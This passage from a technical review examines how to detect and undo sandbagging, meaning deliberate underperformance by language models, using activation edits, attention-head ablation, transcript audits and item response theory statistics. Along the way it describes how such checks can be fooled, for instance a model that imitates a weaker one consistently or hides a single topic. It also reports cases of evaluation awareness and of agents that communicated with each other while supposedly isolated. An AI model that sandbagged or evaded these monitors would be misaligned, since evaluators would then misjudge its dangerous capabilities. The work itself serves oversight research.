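Two papers from 2026 report recovering withheld performance without retraining. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with several kinds of installed underperformance. They recorded each model's internal state on 40 questions, once while it answered honestly and once while it held back, and averaged the difference. Then, while the model was holding back, they reset the component of its internal state along that average difference to its honest value at a single layer.

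They measure success as the share of the lost accuracy that comes back:

R = (accuracy after the edit − sandbagged accuracy) / (honest accuracy − sandbagged accuracy)

A model that scores 90% when answering honestly, 20% when holding back and 85% after the edit has an R of 65/70, or about 0.93, because the edit recovered 65 of the 70 missing percentage points. The edit worked in 28 of 33 runs, with a median R of 0.96. It failed at every layer on one harder type of model. A second method restored those models' performance, but it requires the trigger that makes them answer honestly.

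In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of a text. In four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters, they measured which heads were active together across 400 questions and sorted them into groups. Connections within the groups became sparser when a model was underperforming. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered more accuracy than switching off the same number of random heads, with all four grouping methods they used.

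Switching off a few attention heads lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. This could help detection, because training had raised honest models' scores and made them look as if they had been holding back. If switching off heads raises scores only in models that are holding back, a large gain would be stronger evidence than a gain from training.

But both methods start by comparing the same model's honest and sandbagged behaviour, and an evaluator with an unfamiliar model doesn't have examples of each to compare. The evaluator could create a substitute by telling the model to underperform, though an instruction may not change the model internally in the same way as training does. An experiment by Taylor and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the substitute, because probes trained on examples of prompted sandbagging detected Cedar on some tests, missed it on another and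 never detected Oak.

### Putting the gap on an ability scale

All these studies report gains in percentage points, which are hard to compare. Take an item with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0. If a model's ability rises from 0 to 0.5, its chance of passing goes up by 18 points. If another model's ability rises by the same amount, from 1.5 to 2, its chance goes up by only 5 points because it already passed nearly every time.

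An IRT scale would remove this problem. What follows is a proposal, since a limited search found no study that has measured elicitation this way. The evaluator would test the model once as it comes and once after elicitation, using items calibrated on the same scale, and take the difference:

G = θ(elicited) − θ(default)

The second test should use new questions, so that the model doesn't get credit for remembering its training example.

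G by itself has the same weakness as a gain in percentage points, since honest models improve as well. The evaluator would have to put a number of honest models through the same elicitation and record their average gain, μ, and the spread of their true gains, s. The suspect's gain is then unusual to the degree

z = (G − μ) / √(SE₁² + SE₂² + s²)

This is the earlier formula for comparing two ability estimates, adjusted for the gains of honest models. Suppose both standard errors are again 0.21 and a model gains 1.2 units. Measured against no change, that gain is four standard errors. But if honest models gain 0.4 on average (μ) with a spread of 0.3 (s), z is only 1.9, and about 3% of honest models would gain at least as much. Because elicitation routinely helps honest models, most of the work is estimating μ and s, which requires training runs on models nobody suspects.

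Replacing each accuracy with an ability could put Tan and colleagues' R on the same scale. Calculating R would still require knowing the model's honest ability, so it suits experiments on models whose hidden ability is already known. Values above 1 would also need careful interpretation. Oak's R after training, calculated in percentage points, was about 2.7.

The scale holds only if elicitation changes the model's ability and not the difficulty of the items. Tic-tac-toe violates this condition because the example made that one task trivial without making the model better at anything else. A person-fit statistic could help here, though it is rarely used this way. If the elicited model's answers look like those of an honest stronger model, the new estimate is probably sound. If the model now passes a few hard items but still fails the easy ones, the training more likely taught it a trick.

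To decide on safeguards, the evaluator would compare the elicited ability with the threshold and use G only to judge whether to examine the model more closely.

### What developers and evaluators check now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes a direct check for sandbagging. Anthropic drew 500 random transcripts from automated chemical and biological evaluations and 300 from automated cyber evaluations. Another model graded each one from 0 to 10 for signs of sandbagging, and none scored above 1. One transcript scored above 2 for generally strange behaviour. It contained a malformed tool call followed by gibberish, and Anthropic saw no sign that this was deliberate.

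The biological transcripts came from a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards. Using this version removes refusals as a cause of low scores and is also a form of elicitation. The check seems to be fairly standard practice at the company. *Sandbagging*, a summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar review of 1,000 transcripts, in which the grader looked for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness.

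Anthropic fairly calls its September audit "lightweight". If the grader would flag 0.4% of all such transcripts, a random sample of 800 would contain at least one of these about 96% of the time, so obvious sandbagging must be rare. But the audit can't detect sandbagging that the grader wouldn't recognise, and reading transcripts failed against Cedar. Anthropic also reports that the model is among the most capable it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

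A model may also treat a situation as a test without saying so. Anthropic used a tool that translates internal activity into words to study transcripts that its monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early snapshot of the model. In one long emotional-support conversation, the tool's output described a graded exercise, although neither the prompts nor the replies mentioned grading. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that, for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of behavioural audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour. The audits examined conduct rather than ability, so the figure is not direct evidence about sandbagging.

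Anthropic uses IRT for a different purpose, to see whether progress is speeding up. It fits an IRT model to many benchmark results to produce a single capability index, and refits it 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks to get error bars. Mythos 5.1 scored 162, with a 95% interval from 158 to 169. The interval reflects the choice of benchmarks and would look much the same if Mythos 5.1 had held back on all of them.

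#### Evidence from ordinary use

Some of the most persuasive evidence against hidden ability comes from public use rather than tests. In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents or evidence of dramatic new capabilities. Large numbers of users trying to get good work out of a model elicit its abilities in a way no laboratory can match, but this evidence arrives only after the decision to release the model.

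A company can get evidence from everyday use before it releases a model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that recent Claude models had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company judged their capabilities mainly by a survey of 16 staff. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic likewise gives most weight to its staff's daily use of the model before release. Sixteen people are a small sample, but a model hiding its research ability from them would have to do mediocre work for weeks, not just on a recognisable test. Daily use is much less help in assessing whether a model could help build biological weapons, because staff don't use it for that.

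METR also examined Mythos 5.1 before its release. It had ten working days of access through an interface that showed the model's reasoning, and it ran three evaluations of its own. But it relied mainly on a questionnaire, an interview with an employee, and scores that Anthropic supplied on 212 benchmarks. If the model had held back on those benchmarks, the scores METR used would have been too low, and its published findings don't describe a separate test for that. They also don't mention permission to train the model, although training was the most effective tool in the auditing game.

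None of these documents describes a check based on response-pattern statistics. They come from one developer and one evaluator, so others may do more, or do it without publishing it. Such a check would cover a gap in the transcript review, where the grader appears to score each transcript separately. If a model failed every virology question with a plausible mistake, and virology made up 15% of the test, a sample of 500 transcripts would contain about 75 of these failures, and each could look like an ordinary error. It is suspicious that they all fall on one topic, and a person-fit statistic or a simple comparison of topic scores could detect this pattern from answers the developer already has.

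## Whether language models meet the assumptions

If honest language models often depart from IRT's predictions, response-pattern checks will raise false alarms, and an evaluator who loosens the cutoff to avoid them will miss more sandbagging. Several recent studies have tested IRT's assumptions on language models, and most found violations.

### One ability

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used factor analysis to estimate how many abilities underlie scores on their eight safety benchmarks. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain many correlated scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but they are confident only that there are at least two.

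Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse more harmless ones on OR-Bench-Hard, so models with high ability on one benchmark tended to have low ability on the other. A single ability estimate for all eight benchmarks would therefore mean very little. Evaluators can still use person-fit statistics if they calibrate each benchmark separately.

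A single benchmark can mix abilities too. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed 81 models' answers to HarmBench, which contains direct harmful requests, harmful requests placed in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They fitted IRT models to four fifths of the answers and measured how well each one predicted the rest. The best IRT model with one ability had a log-loss of 0.322 (lower is better), and one with a separate ability for each type of request had a log-loss of 0.258.

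Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.79 with ability on scenario requests, but at only 0.45 with ability on copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. When they removed the copyright items, a second ability still improved the predictions, but only from 0.293 to 0.278.

The sandbagging audit by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used only HarmBench's direct requests, so it avoided most of this mixing. The l_z statistic might have done worse on the full benchmark.

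An honest model can have a low l_z because its ability varies by subject. In a hypothetical biology test, 20 items on genetics are fairly easy (difficulty −1) and 20 on virology are fairly hard (difficulty 1), all with a discrimination of 1.5. An honest model has an ability of −0.5 in genetics and 0.5 in virology. An evaluator who assumes a single ability will estimate it at about 0, and the model will fail more easy items and pass more hard ones than that estimate predicts. Its l_z will average about −2.3, low enough for most cutoffs to flag it.

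If we swap the two abilities, l_z averages about +1.4. The model's responses look more regular than those of an ordinary honest model, so it could hide some of its virology knowledge before l_z fell low enough to look suspicious. The same violation can therefore cause false alarms for some models and missed detections for others.

If the evaluator tries to fix this by estimating a separate ability for each topic, a model that hides its virology knowledge will just get a low virology estimate, and its answers within the topic may look normal. To detect the hiding, the evaluator would have to compare the estimates across topics, which requires knowing how closely topic abilities correlate in honest models.

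#### Default answers

Some honest models have habits that look like a separate ability. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models had totals only 14 right answers apart, yet on 2,158 items one was right and the other wrong. That is fewer than the roughly 2,800 disagreements expected if each model had simply had a 56% chance of passing every item.

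One yes-or-no task gives much clearer evidence. A model got all 122 items right when the correct answer was "Yes" and all 128 wrong when it was "No". Another model did exactly the opposite. The data record only whether each answer was right, but each model probably gave the same answer every time.

Nobody had told these models to underperform, but an evaluator who counted how often they gave each answer would see the same kind of pattern that Cacioli found in a sandbagging Llama model, which kept choosing the letter E. The l_z statistic could also flag them, since a model that always says "Yes" fails easy items whose answer is "No" and passes hard ones whose answer is "Yes".

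Luo and colleagues added a term to the IRT model for each test-taker's tendency to do better when a particular answer is correct. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect grouping, the grouping of yes-or-no items by correct answer scored 0.96 before this correction, 0.37 after it, and 0.11 with a separate term for each task.

Such a correction would reduce false alarms, but it would also hide a model that sandbags by always picking E. It may not improve the ability estimates either. In a separate test with 17 models, adding terms for answer letters lowered the estimates' correlation with a ranking based on the text of the options from 0.98 to 0.88. It may be simpler to score the text from the start. Luo and colleagues found that items grouped less by correct answer when they compared the probabilities a model gave to the full options rather than to the letters.

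### Enough independent test-takers

Language models are few and often related, which makes it hard to estimate item parameters well. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six real benchmarks. Classical methods could become too demanding to run on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle the size but could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve, both of which are common in AI evaluation.

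Calibrating with more models reduces the error in item parameters, but slowly. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found in simulations that this error falls with the square root of the number of test-takers. To halve the error in a calibration with 192 models, an evaluator would need 768.

In the split-half experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the most discriminating items lost most of their apparent discrimination without prior assumptions, which shows how large the estimation error can be. When they compared IRT models, most of their tests favoured the 2PL, but a criterion that heavily penalises extra parameters favoured the 1PL on seven of the eight benchmarks. They attribute this to the size of the penalty, which is reasonable because the fitted discriminations varied so widely, though some of that variation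 is estimation error.

Overestimated discriminations cause false alarms. If an item's true discrimination is 1, a model one unit above its difficulty will fail it 27% of the time. If calibration gives an estimate of 2.5, the expected failure rate is 8%, so an ordinary failure looks suspicious.

Setting the cutoff from the scores of real honest models corrects for this on average, though the noisy parameters still make sandbagging harder to detect. The honest models should be ones the evaluator left out of the calibration, because item parameters partly fit the quirks of the models used to estimate them, making those models look more regular than a new honest model would.

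#### Related models

Many models share a developer, training data or even a base model. Four developers, Alibaba, Mistral, OpenAI and Google, supplied 88 of the 192 models in the calibration by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. If N models come in families of size m, and family members' answers to an item still have a correlation of ρ after accounting for ability, the calibration is worth roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

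independent models. With 192 models in families of five and a correlation of 0.5, that is only 64, and the errors in the item parameters would be about 1.7 times as large as the raw count suggests.

It is unclear how strong these family effects are. When Takayama and Shimizu plotted ability against average performance on questions about government and politics, models derived from Mistral formed a separate band. By contrast, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that models' errors on numerical estimation questions were no more alike within families than between them. Models from different families made many of the same errors. Errors shared across families do less harm to IRT, because they just make an item difficult for every model.

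#### Making better use of few models

The easiest remedy is to use prior assumptions, which helped considerably in the split-half experiment. Another option is to ignore discrimination. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested ways of choosing items for a short test and found that using difficulty alone was safest. Considering discrimination as well made the short test less faithful to the full MMLU benchmark, apparently because discrimination varied between languages. An evaluator with few models may do better with the 1PL for the same reason, even though it describes the items more crudely.

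Takayama and Shimizu suggest getting more information from each model by recording the probability it gives to the right answer, as well as whether it answers correctly. Their simulations started with 100 models scored only as right or wrong. Adding 50 models with recorded probabilities reduced the error slightly more than adding another 100 scored only as right or wrong. This assumes that the probabilities are less noisy than single answers. But some closed models don't reveal their probabilities, and models that reason before answering often have no simple probability to record.

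A calibration can also go out of date. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) notes that IRT defines ability and difficulty relative to a population, so estimates can change when new systems join it. An evaluator who recalibrates should keep some items and models from the old version. Otherwise, an apparent drop in ability may reflect only a change in the scale.

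### The same item parameters for every model

Stewart and colleagues also checked whether HarmBench items work the same way for models from different developers. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of similar estimated ability, and the two groups differed on 13 of the 398 items.

When the researchers matched the models by ability on each type of request, only one item still differed between the developers. Most of the apparent difference may therefore have come from treating several abilities as one. But the new matching used the same items that were being tested, so it could have hidden some real differences. With only 11 models in one group, the test could also detect only large differences.

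Even 13 items are only 3% of the benchmark, and an evaluator could leave them out. A model whose developer isn't represented in the calibration is a bigger worry, because nobody can know in advance which items will behave differently for it.

#### Training on the test

If a model has seen some test items in training, those items are easier for it than for other models. A model that has memorised a few hard questions will pass them while failing easier ones it hasn't seen, so l_z may flag its responses as unusual even though it isn't hiding any capabilities.

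Wrong answer keys can help detect memorisation, because a model that has memorised a key will agree with its errors, while one that knows the subject should disagree. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) identified likely errors in the answer keys of several benchmarks. One reward model, a type of model that rates other models' answers, agreed with these likely errors 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel think it may have trained on the test items or become too closely tuned to the benchmark, but the answers alone can't show which.

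Memorisation can also distort the calibration. If most of the calibration models have memorised an item, the item will look easy, and an honest model that has never seen it and answers wrongly may appear to be failing on purpose. Keeping items private avoids this problem unless they leak.

#### Questions that are easy for people

Questions that people find easy can be hard for models, so it isn't safe for an evaluator to choose easy check items by judgement or borrow item parameters from human exams. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared students with 168 combinations of models and prompts on reading-comprehension questions. The correlation between how often models and students chose each wrong option was only 0.315, which suggests that the two groups go wrong for partly different reasons. An honest model could easily fail several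 questions that a person would call trivial, so the evaluator should use other models' results to choose easy items.

### Sound items

Some benchmark items have a wrong answer key, more than one defensible answer or a faulty scoring rule. A capable model that answers such an item correctly will be marked wrong.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) studied GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which human reviewers had marked 88 of 997 items as invalid. In the paper's comparison, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the benchmark was revised and ranked second afterwards. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a faulty scorer that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

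A few wrong answers in the key can make an honest model look like a sandbagger. On a test of 100 items with a discrimination of 1.5 and difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3, an honest model with an ability of 1 should pass some items 95% of the time. If the key is wrong for five of those items and the model answers all five correctly, its l_z falls by about 2.5. A weaker model that sometimes made the same mistake as the key would look more normal. These false alarms therefore mainly affect the most capable models, which developers most need to test.

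The damage is smaller if the calibration included strong models. They will also have failed the five items, so the items' fitted discriminations will be low and another failure will have little effect on the ability estimate. This doesn't help a developer testing a model stronger than all the calibration models.

#### Finding the bad items

Land and Bikel look for items that strong models fail more often than weak ones. They use a four-parameter model, which adds a ceiling, d, to the 3PL:

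P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

The ceiling is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model will match the answer key. For a sound item it should be close to 1. The researchers fit each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and compare the average log-likelihoods:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

When d = 0, the chance of matching the key falls as ability rises. If Δℓ is positive, this pattern fits the answers better, so the key is probably wrong.

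They applied the method to 114 models and nearly 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. It flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabelled or had no clear answer, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. These figures rely on assessments by a language model, GPT-5.4, which was given several strong models' assessments of each item. Truong and colleagues used human reviewers and simpler statistics, such as the correlation between an item and the total score. Up to 84% of the items they flagged had real faults.

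Removing the bad items would clearly reduce false alarms, but deleting every flagged item may also remove the evidence of sandbagging. If several of the strongest calibration models are hiding their knowledge of virology, they will fail virology questions that weaker models pass, and a wrong answer key produces the same pattern. Someone therefore has to check the key before the evaluator deletes an item. For dangerous biology, this takes an expert. Land and Bikel had this difficulty with GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, and treated all its keys as correct because they were too hard to judge without specialist knowledge.

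### Fixed ability and repeatable answers

A model's ability is easiest to treat as fixed when each question comes in a new conversation and nobody changes the model during the test. Its score can still depend on how the questions are worded. In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) tested seven small open models on eight tasks, using both original and reworded questions. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, the original wording gave a systematically different score, by up to 15 percentage points. A task's original wording could raise one model's score and lower another's. GPT-4.1 was also sensitive to wording.

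For items with a discrimination of 1.5 that a model passes about half the time, a 15-point change in the pass rate corresponds to about 0.4 units of ability. When an evaluator compares two forty-item tests, a drop of about 0.5 units is enough to suggest uniform sandbagging. A change of wording between the tests could therefore cause much of a suspicious drop, or hide a real one. If the new wording made every item slightly harder, it would affect l_z less, because the ability estimate would account for most of the change.

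The scoring method can also shift the results. Takayama and Shimizu compared results for 22 models that two public leaderboards had both tested on MMLU. One leaderboard recorded the probability of the right answer and the other recorded whether the model's answer was right. The second tended to give higher ability estimates. Most of the average gap disappeared when they converted the probabilities into answers by taking the most likely option. The remaining differences varied in size and direction between models and subjects, so subtracting a constant wouldn't remove them.

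Agent tasks depend on even more choices, such as which tools the model has and how long it may think. To compare a model with its past performance, an evaluator should keep the prompts, tools and reasoning budget the same, and treat any new combination as a new test-taker. Jo and Wilson recommend asking each question in many wordings and averaging the results.

#### How much answers vary between runs

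Hosted models don't always repeat their answers. If every score has the same chance r of flipping, two runs will differ on a share 2r(1 − r) of the items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured median differences of 2.8% and 25% with two scorers, which would imply flip rates of about 1.4% and 15%.

Flipped answers can make a check based on easy items unreliable. A rule that flags any model failing three or more of ten easy items would wrongly flag 1.2% of honest models with no flips, 2.1% with a 1.4% flip rate, and 27% with a 15% flip rate.

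Calibrating with the same scorer prevents most of these false alarms, because the expected pass rates will include the noise. But the noise still makes every item less discriminating, so the check will miss more sandbagging. A fixed answer key or a more stable scorer is better where the task allows it.

### Independent tasks

Putting each question in a separate conversation helps keep a model's answers independent, since the model has no memory of earlier questions. But *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that this isn't enough, because two questions may still both depend on something other than the ability being measured.

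Agent tasks often share steps. In a set of 40 cyber tasks, five might require the same network scanner, and a model that can't get the scanner to run will fail all five. If all 40 tasks come in groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3 after accounting for ability, the variance of the ability estimate is about 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times what the usual formula gives. A reported standard error of 0.32 should then be about 0.47. If the tasks within each group are also similarly difficult, the variance of l_z grows by the same factor, and a cutoff meant to flag 5% of honest models flags about 13%.

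The evaluator can treat each group as one item with a score from 0 to 5. This makes the error estimates more accurate, but leaves only eight items. It also loses some evidence, because a model that deliberately fails every task involving the scanner produces the same results as one that can't run it. Reading the transcripts may help distinguish the two.

Test-takers must also be independent of one another during the test, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with each other.

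### What retesting can solve

Unlike a human examinee, a language model doesn't tire when an evaluator tests it thousands of times, and it won't remember earlier tests if each one starts a new conversation. Repeating tests this way solves some of the problems above, but not all of them.

When one model answered the same question repeatedly in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, its estimates scattered almost independently around its own average. Averaging them removed the scatter but not the error in that average. Takayama and Shimizu similarly argue that, in calibration, repeated answers from one model can reduce noise but don't add independent test-takers.

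Running models several times on each item also lets researchers check the IRT model more directly. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) did this and measured how often a stronger model did worse on an item than a weaker one. All the benchmarks passed this check and the study's others. This is encouraging, but a new model may not follow an ordering that holds for most pairs of models.

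Repeating the whole test does little to reduce false alarms. If the probabilities in IRT described chance variation between runs, a model with a 90% chance of passing each item would get different results on 18% of items when it took the test twice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a median of 2.8% with the more stable scorer. Most of what IRT treats as chance therefore seems to be a stable feature of how a particular model handles a particular item. An honest model with an odd pattern will produce nearly the same pattern next time, and l_z will flag it again.

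New questions are more useful than repeated ones. A person can answer perhaps a few hundred questions before getting tired, while a model can answer thousands, which is enough to estimate a separate ability for every topic. Rewording the questions shows how much a score depends on phrasing. The evaluator can also give the same questions with different prompts, tools or amounts of thinking time, and measure each effect instead of assuming it is small.

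Repeated testing can't add independent model families to the calibration or correct a wrong answer key. It also can't make a model try, and a model that consistently imitates a weaker one will keep doing so when retested.

Some sandbagging models may fail to answer consistently, though. A model that knows 80% of the answers and deliberately gets a random half of those wrong will score 40%, but two runs will disagree on about 40% of the items. An honest model with the same score would normally fail mostly the same items each time. A high rate of disagreement could be a useful warning sign, provided the evaluator knows how much honest models vary under the same settings. The model could avoid this disagreement by using a fixed rule to choose which questions to fail, such as failing everything on one topic, but l_z would then be more likely to detect it.
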